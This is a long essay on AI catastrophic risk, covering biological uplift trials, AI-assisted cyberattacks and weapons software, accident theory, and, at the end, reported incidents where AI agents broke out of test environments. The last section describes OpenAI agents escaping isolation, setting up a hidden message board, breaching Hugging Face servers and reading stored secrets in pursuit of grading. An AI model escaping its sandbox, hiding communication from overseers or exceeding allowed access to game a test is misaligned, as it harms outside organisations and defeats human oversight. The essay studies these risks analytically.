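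People who are alarmed can argue that the laboratory tasks were too ordinary. Nobody posts videos on how to make a dangerous virus, so an LLM might matter much more for that work. Sceptics can answer that rarer methods need even more practice. Hong and colleagues tested neither claim, so their results cannot settle the disagreement.

The laboratory trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

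### From mid-2025 to late 2026

Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. Companies released four new leading models during the trial, according to METR. Since then, AI agents have become much better at long tasks, and newer models less often make some of the kinds of mistakes that held novices back. A novice can probably now download an open-weight model at least as good as those in the trial.

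Most of the newer evidence comes from system cards, the reports on safety tests that developers publish with their models. For the card on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best plan contained two.

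A fall in the average number of mistakes from 6.6 to 4.3 changes nothing for an attacker who follows the plan, because one mistake is enough to ruin it. But further progress could suddenly start to matter. If we assume for simplicity that the 18 mistakes are equally likely and independent, fewer than one plan in a hundred would be free of them at an average of 4.3. About 15% would be at 1.8, the average below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, and half would be at 0.7. Several trials in a row could therefore produce no plans free of mistakes, and then trials a model or two later could produce many. Even with a perfect plan, an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic stresses remains difficult for experts.

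Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists found it most useful in the subjects they knew least about, though one suspected that they were just worse at spotting its errors there. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study also had trouble spotting errors.

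The results for Mythos 5, in June, were more striking. Anthropic set up six teams, each with a biologist and somebody skilled at using LLMs, and asked them to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better and more workable strategies than any of the teams with one. Graders estimated that work of this quality would normally take about 72 working days, but the teams did it in 16 hours.

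The exercise had only six teams, its task was defensive, and nobody tested the strategies, but it still suggests that an LLM can make up for a missing speciality in someone who is already a good biologist. In a separate trial, five teams without specialist knowledge of the subject wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, and the least in obtaining and producing the material. Every plan had at least one critical gap.

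Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge such results. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached this threshold. A model reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team and improve its chances of success. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about the second threshold.

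These are a company's judgements of its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the verdict on rare experts rests mostly on the opinions of testers, who found that the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. These opinions come from small panels and are hard for others to replicate. Testers may underrate a model if they write poor prompts, or overrate it if they miss its mistakes.

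The standard of comparison is changing too. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to estimate how much risk Beam's release would add. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but if every developer compares its model with the last one, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic avoided this problem for Mythos Preview by comparing it with the tools of 2023.

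### Anthropic's five cases

Trials cannot show whether anyone wants AI's help with biological attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and several had links to state-supported research. Anthropic closed the accounts it found, but one user soon regained access.

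Anthropic calls the users working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It also says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, includes the word "possible", but readers could easily think Anthropic had claimed more than it did.

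Claude's help varied. In one of the virus cases, the user worked with some of Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with planning, data and writing. In another, a newer model drafted a full grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known mass-casualty weapons. The filters let through most of the work on venoms and toxins, much of which could equally lead to medicines.

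Anthropic reasonably compares the difficulty of judging such users to the situation at Biopreparat, where scientists often did not know what their own work was for. It also argues that openly hostile requests tend to come from unsophisticated people, while capable people make their work look legitimate. The problem with this reasoning is that an ordinary-looking conversation is then no reassurance, and almost any virologist in a rival state could look suspicious. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts and judged most to be ordinary civilian science.

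Outsiders cannot check the cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but readers have to trust a company that recommends and runs a programme giving approved users access to its strongest biological models.

The five cases show, as no trial could, that trained scientists, some of them in state programmes, found these models useful enough to go to considerable trouble to use them. None of the cases involved a terrorist, a novice or an attack.

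### Novices or experts?

People who worry about AI and biology disagree about whose abilities matter most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for Hong and colleagues' trial, distinguishes two effects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). AI may lower the barriers for people with little expertise, and may "raise the ceiling of harm" by helping sophisticated groups develop worse pathogens.

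Novices are a concern mainly because there are so many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens, a tiny number compared with those who can use a chatbot. Experts are fewer, but they have already passed most of the barriers. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. He died before a trial, but if the FBI was right, he already had the knowledge, materials and skill he needed, and the only barrier left was intent.

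*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also considers people with training in a neighbouring field. An LLM may help them fill a gap in their knowledge, whereas it mostly gives specialists speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong. This group deserves more attention than it gets, because its members already have laboratory skills, which most of Hong and colleagues' novices lacked, and Anthropic's crop exercise suggests that AI can supply much of the specialist knowledge they are missing.

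Some invented figures illustrate how the groups compare. Suppose that 30,000 specialists would each have a 50% chance of making a dangerous pathogen if they tried, and that 3 million other people with some biological training would each have a 0.1% chance. If the same small share of each group tried, specialists would have five times as many successes as the others. AI could at most double the specialists' chance, to 100%. But if it raised the others' chance to 1%, they would have twice as many successes as the specialists had without AI.

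On these assumptions, people outside the small group of specialists matter more for how often an attack might happen, while specialists matter more for how bad it could be, since only they are likely to produce something worse than nature has. A threat to civilisation depends mostly on severity, so whether AI helps specialists is the more important question here, but there is less evidence about it. Anthropic's tests suggest that AI speeds up expert research, but the experts in those tests wrote and judged plans without carrying them out.

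One reason for scepticism is that a state with specialists already has most of what AI could add, and has good reason not to release a disease that would reach its own people. Another is that the groups with the fewest such inhibitions have usually been small and, like Aum Shinrikyo, not very good at biology. The danger grows if AI makes such a group competent, or if it helps a state develop a pathogen that later escapes. Neither has happened as far as anyone knows, and trials so far have not shown that AI can make an untrained group competent.

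### The trials that should change minds

The obvious next step for studying novices is to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with models from late 2026. A METR researcher suggests that an uplift of 15 percentage points would have clear implications for policy. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would more than triple the share of participants who finish. Such a result should change the minds of sceptics who base their case on tacit skill, especially if participants also had to combine the steps into one procedure, which the first trial did not require.

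By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 110 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect that large, and more than 400 to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. The first trial took four people more than a year. It cost 1.9 million dollars, less than some sets of test questions, so money is not the main obstacle. METR's author would like such trials every six months.

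A trial with trained biologists should matter more to people who are alarmed. The biologists would attempt an unfamiliar but harmless laboratory task that only a few specialists can normally do, some with current models and some without. If those with AI did no better than the rest, the crop exercise would look like a success only on paper, and the fear that AI can replace rare experts would lose much of its support. If they matched the specialists, it would be hard to keep treating tacit skill as a reliable defence against people with laboratory experience.

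Such a trial would be difficult to run. Specialists are scarce and vary widely in ability, success at new research is hard to define, and the organisers would have to choose a task that taught nobody anything dangerous. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Hong and colleagues' results, suggests that about 100 randomly assigned experts would probably be enough. That is true only if the effect is large. With 50 people in each group, a trial could reliably detect a rise in success from 30% to 60%, but it would probably miss a rise from 30% to 40%. A finding of no significant difference would then leave the question roughly as unsettled as Hong and colleagues' results did, so the organisers and their critics should agree beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter.

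## Does AI give attackers the advantage in cyberattacks and armed violence?

Someone who gets good advice from an LLM about a biological virus still has to do the laboratory work, but most cyberattacks have no such physical step. An AI agent can write a program, run it and correct its own mistakes, so improvements in models soon lead to better attacks. Agents can also find and repair software flaws, and the dispute is over whether attackers or defenders gain more.

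### How the offence-defence balance works

Attackers have an advantage when an attack costs much less than preventing it, as when an army fires a missile worth millions to shoot down a cheap drone. In computing, defenders have to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. But defenders know their own systems, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

Speed matters too. Once somebody discovers a flaw, attackers race to use it and defenders race to fix it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers already needed only days to turn a new flaw into a weapon, and that AI could cut this to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time falls from five days to six hours, while three organisations take as long as ever to make repairs:

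| Organisation | Time to repair | Exposed before AI | Exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 1 day | not at all | 18 hours |
| Bank | 10 days | 5 days | nearly 10 days |
| Hospital | 90 days | 85 days | nearly 90 days |

Faster attacks most affect organisations that used to repair their systems in time. If the software company uses AI to cut its repair time to under six hours, it is safe again. It may end up safer than before, because it can also use AI to search its code for flaws before selling it. A hospital has fewer options, because it has to wait for the companies that sold it software and scanners to supply repairs, and it cannot simply switch off a machine that patients need.

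The hospital in this example was already exposed nearly all the time, so its exposure hardly changes, but more people now find it worth attacking. If a criminal has a 10% chance of extorting £20,000, an attempt is worth £2,000 on average. That is too little for a team whose time costs £5,000, but enough for somebody with an AI agent that costs £500. Anthropic thinks this is already happening, and that cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable".

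In November 2023, the council for Scotland's Western Isles was hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that auditors later found many of the flaws behind the attack had been identified in 2021–22 but not fixed. An AI that found the same flaws again would have been little help to a council that had not acted on them the first time. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want governments to fund the defence of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as better tools.

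### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

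Less than a year later, lone operators were running campaigns that would once have needed a team. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, a single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics. Criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Some breaches took only two or three hours.

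None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly exploited stolen passwords, software with unfixed flaws and people who fell for deceptive messages. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. Anthropic concludes that autonomy increases the speed and scale of an operation but does not by itself determine how severe the harm is. On this evidence, AI has so far made serious attacks easier and more common. It has done much less to increase the harm from the worst attacks, which it would have to do to threaten civilisation.

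The evidence has a large gap, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. No AI company can see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so 14 out of 42 is not a typical success rate. It found no cyberattacks that used its strongest models. That may be because their safeguards worked, but it means the cases show only what attackers could do with weaker models.

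National statistics should help to fill the gap, but they are hard to interpret. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC helped with 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, O'Sullivan reports. Its previous annual review had counted 204 nationally significant incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'*. The apparent fall may reflect a change in how the agency classifies incidents, because its chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference between the two reviews that the number was "fairly steady". The figures are weak evidence of a fall, but they don't show a surge during a year of rapid progress in AI.

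Horne warned in November of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find on a huge scale, rather than new kinds of attack. The NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware involving AI will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their warning calls for some caution because many of them sell AI or security services, but the NCSC does not, and its forecast is similar.

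A very serious cyberattack hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025. It stopped the company's production in Britain and threatened about 200,000 jobs at its suppliers, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Nearly two months later, some sites were only just restarting. Ten such attacks at once would be a national emergency, but the factories would be undamaged and could restart once their computers were restored.

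### Rockets and drone software

Weapons are more like biology, in that somebody has to build and test a physical object. Anthropic described six cases from the past year in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four groups were developing software for weapons. Of the other two users, one was buying goods for Russian defence customers and the other was gathering intelligence on an American microwave weapon.

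The group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes, one of which aimed for a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a working weapon. One failed test proves little, since experienced rocket engineers have them too. But the case does show that an LLM could replace the programmers, though not the testing. Closing the accounts did not end the work, because the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

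In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team worked on software that would let a swarm of attack drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto electronic boards, but Anthropic does not report that a swarm ever flew. The team said it had money from Russian state bodies, which Anthropic could not confirm.

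In all four software cases, the users already had access to hardware and, like the virologists in Anthropic's biological cases, relevant expertise. AI seems to have let small, skilled groups do the work of larger ones.

### Could cheap drones become weapons of mass killing?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone while acting alone. The war in Ukraine has since given both armies a strong reason to automate, because each side jams the radio signals that pilots use to steer drones, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to jam. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that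 this ability raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though people still chose those targets.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that removing the pilot would turn small drones into weapons of mass destruction. Flying 10,000 piloted drones at once takes about 10,000 pilots. If the drones fly themselves, a few people could launch them all, and could program them to kill only people of a certain age or ethnic group. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones kill students and politicians.

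Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology and a former US Army Ranger, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film made several doubtful assumptions, namely that governments would mass-produce such drones for killing civilians, fail to develop defences and then let terrorists obtain large numbers of them. His point about production now looks weaker than the others, since Russia and Ukraine make millions of small drones a year, though for use against each other's armies. Both countries have also developed defences, including nets, jammers and drones that hunt other drones. These protect soldiers and some roads near the front, but few cities elsewhere have similar defences.

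If a drone costs about $500, a group with $5 million could buy about 10,000 of them. If half of those drones killed one person each, which is generous to the attacker, about 5,000 people would die, more than in the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the same rate, killing a tenth of humanity would take about 1.6 billion drones and cost $800 billion. Only the richest states, which already have nuclear weapons, could pay for that.

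Real drones have been much less deadly to civilians. UN human rights monitors counted about 400 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine from February 2022 to April 2025. Most of these drones had human pilots and many were aimed at soldiers, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people an autonomous swarm could kill in a deliberate massacre. Russell is probably right that such a massacre is becoming possible, and a government could use the same weapons for genocide or to terrorise its own people. But drones, unlike diseases, don't multiply, so they are unlikely to bring down civilisation unless their use leads to a larger war.

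### Can defenders be warned first?

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check, for instance, that a software update comes from its maker. The companies told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

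Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publication gave criminals nothing to exploit.

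The December discovery is a good test of whether defenders can use a head start, and the results so far are fairly encouraging. Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the new standards faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. About 70% of Britain's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Nobody has reported an attack that uses the weaknesses.

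Defenders were also lucky to have a replacement ready, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, not for AI. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said in July that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the mathematical problems on which such codes depend, which would leave defenders with nothing to move to. Anthropic has already published a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new standards. The attack is unrelated to the December weaknesses and no machine can carry it out today, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, sensibly treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

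A warning cannot protect encrypted data that an enemy has already copied. According to the NSA advisory reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Defenders' head start may also be short. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same, and it might be in a country whose government would rather use the weaknesses than report them.

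Because the details were secret, organisations could not tell which systems to replace first. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods, was affected. Geller (2026) then reported, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that specialists said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

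As with ordinary repairs, the warning's value will depend on how quickly the slowest organisations act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. If most hospitals and power companies have moved to the new standards before the first real attack, that will show that defenders can benefit from finding a flaw first. An attack in 2028 on systems that were due for replacement in 2030 would suggest that warnings are of little use to the organisations that most need them.

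### From grave harm to a threat to civilisation

No known cyberattack or drone attack has come close to crippling a whole society for long. To do so, an attack would probably have to knock out electricity or finance across many countries at once, interfere with nuclear weapons, or start a war between major powers.

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. Grids also use many different kinds of equipment, and attackers used to have to study each kind. AI weakens this protection, since Anthropic's cases show AI agents quickly making sense of systems that the people using the agents did not understand. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns of a "cascading cyber crisis" in which coordinated or connected attacks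 spread rapidly.

A cyberattack on a power grid would be most dangerous if it could physically destroy equipment. Engineers can restart a grid that has shut down, but a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Governments could learn much about this risk by practising a restart without the usual computer networks, and by comparing their stock of spare transformers with the number that one attack could plausibly damage. If grids can restart within days and spares are plentiful, an attack on electricity alone would be a recoverable disaster.

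**Finance.** The theft from 200 customers of one software supplier is a reason to worry about banks that share suppliers. An attacker who secretly altered account records would do more lasting damage than one who took a payment system offline for a day, because nobody would know which records to trust. But banks keep backups, regulators can suspend trading, and central banks can lend money while the records are corrected. A financial collapse would also leave farms, factories and power stations intact. An attack on finance therefore seems the least likely of these routes to end organised society by itself, though it could make another crisis worse. Several large banks could test their ability to recover by rebuilding their accounts from backups at the same time, without help from the suppliers they share.

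An attack on nuclear command systems could clearly do enough harm to threaten civilisation. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. An attacker could start such a war without launching a missile, because a false warning, or the loss of a real warning system, might persuade a government that it had to fire before it lost its own weapons. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm.

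That case supports both sides, because warning systems fail but people can check one source against another. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to break into nuclear command. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover the warning systems those humans rely on. Outsiders can't judge the risk because governments keep the systems and their test results secret. The best evidence would come from teams that attack copies of these systems with the latest models, and from governments willing to tell each other whether the defences held.

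**Escalation between states.** So far, cyberattacks by states have led to less escalation than people have warned. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, and traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on that infrastructure to hostile states. Britain did not go to war over any of them. Governments have evidently learned to treat much hacking as falling short of an armed attack.

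This restraint depends partly on knowing who is responsible, and AI makes that harder. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an operation. Anthropic writes that this is no longer reliable, now that one person can do what once took a government team. During a crisis, a government might blame a rival for the work of a lone activist, or for an AI model that broke into real systems during a test. It would help to know how often governments' first conclusions about an attacker are wrong, and whether these errors are becoming more common. If they are, hotlines and agreed delays before retaliation would become more valuable, because they would give investigators time to identify the attacker, which may take days even when the attack took only hours.

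## Can an AI accident grow into a catastrophe?

A nuclear war started by a faulty warning would be an accident, but most accidents are far smaller and end quickly. Whether an AI accident could keep growing depends on how closely systems are connected and how quickly people can intervene. Sociologists were debating both factors long before LLMs existed.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

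In March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. They concluded the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The plant could have withstood any one of these faults alone.

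The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this case. In some systems, the parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. Perrow calls these interactions complex. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, so a change in one part reaches the others before anyone can contain it. In a normal accident, as Perrow explains in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures combine unexpectedly and set off a cascade. He calls such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Perrow wanted engineers to build these systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one would not spread. Where that was impossible and the stakes were catastrophic, as he thought they were with nuclear power, he wanted society to abandon the system.

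The theory is hard to apply to real disasters. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow cited the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example of the cascades that normal accidents produce. By the end of 2012 he had decided that it was not a normal accident, because the plant's owner had ignored warnings and trained its workers badly. Few organisations do everything right, so almost any accident could be blamed on management. The distinction still matters, because better management can prevent management failures, while preventing normal accidents requires a different design.

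Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what such organisations are supposed to have in common, including backup channels, a strong safety culture, constant training, authority for the people closest to the danger, and a habit of learning from near misses.

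The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent accidents, and no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the alarm triggered the wrong signal at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and the crews of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

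In that case an alarm meant to protect the weapons nearly launched them. Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why such organisations cannot become perfectly safe. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so they fail together. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. People also protect their own interests, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Supporters of high-reliability theory can reply that something always stopped the accident in time. Sagan answers that it was often one person's common sense, which nobody had designed into the system.

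The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only backups as a way to improve safety, when engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake, so it is weak evidence about tightly coupled systems. The organisations that the Berkeley group studied also understood their technology almost completely. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components and flew with more than 3,000 waivers for known problems.

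AI development is much more like the Shuttle program than air traffic control, because developers can't fully explain why a model produces a given output. A good safety culture is still worth having, but it can't make up for that gap in understanding. Loosening the coupling looks more promising, since it limits the damage from failures that nobody predicted.

### Why AI could make accidents spread

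Users of the same model share its faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On a typical day, about ten hospitals will have a system failure, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same system, the average is still ten hospitals a day, but on about one day in a hundred the system fails in every hospital at once.

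A real case shows that shared faults can also go unnoticed. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Doctors were still examining the patients, which limited the harm, but a hospital that had replaced their judgement with the tool would not have had that protection.

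Speed is a second problem. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice that something is wrong, an agent that takes ten actions a second will have taken 6,000 by then. Asking a person to approve every action would solve this but would lose most of the benefit of automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the person would end up approving actions without really checking them. They prefer automatic limits that stop a system when it crosses a threshold people have set in advance.

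Errors can also pass from one system to the next. One AI summarises a patient's notes, a second plans the treatment from the summary, and a third orders the drugs. If the first leaves out an allergy, the third receives a plan with no sign that anything is missing.

### Two cascades that stopped

Two cascades that did not involve modern AI show how far such failures can go. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. American regulators reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September:

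| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | An investment fund's program begins to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its only instruction is to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading programs that had been buying the contracts start to sell them. The price falls by 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The high-speed programs trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other. Between them they add only about 200 to what they own. |
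| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop trading in the contract for five seconds. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The fund's rule was reasonable in a normal market, where high volume means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, the high-speed programs pushed up the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, so the fund's program sold faster as buyers disappeared. The trouble then spread to individual shares, and many firms' systems automatically stopped trading. So few real offers were left that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted manipulating the same market with fake orders, though economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

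A five-second pause in trading was long enough for buyers to return to the futures market. The exchange had set up the pause in advance, and no person could have decided on one in time. Exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

The second cascade took much longer to repair. Early on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update called for 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed, and many computers crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike used a program to catch faulty updates, but a bug in that program let this one through.

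CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many kept crashing before they could receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. By 25 July about 97% of the affected software was running again.

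Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes, but the outage would still have been much worse if more computers had already crashed. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers had, and computers running other operating systems were unaffected. Technicians still had working machines, telephones and electricity. CrowdStrike could have done better by sending the update to a small group of customers first, as it has since promised to do.

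An AI company can also withdraw a faulty model from its own computers within minutes, though every business that depends on the model then loses it at the same time. Slightly wrong answers are harder to notice than a crashed computer, so an AI might give them for weeks, and by then other systems would have stored and acted on them.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2026 four leading AI companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations, so these were accidents.

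OpenAI's incident was the most elaborate. In July its agents escaped a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 12 May, when an agent working on one task left a note for other agents in an internal software store. Agents that should have been working separately began using the store as a message board to share discoveries. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity overloaded the store in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the store, which accidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents soon set up another board.

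The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The agents were looking for solutions to test problems. Most already had the answer they needed but carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade them.

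This case gives some support to both of Perrow's explanations. A store for software packages unexpectedly linked tests that OpenAI thought were separate, which is a complex interaction. OpenAI also had nearly two months to act on the early signs, so this was partly a management failure.

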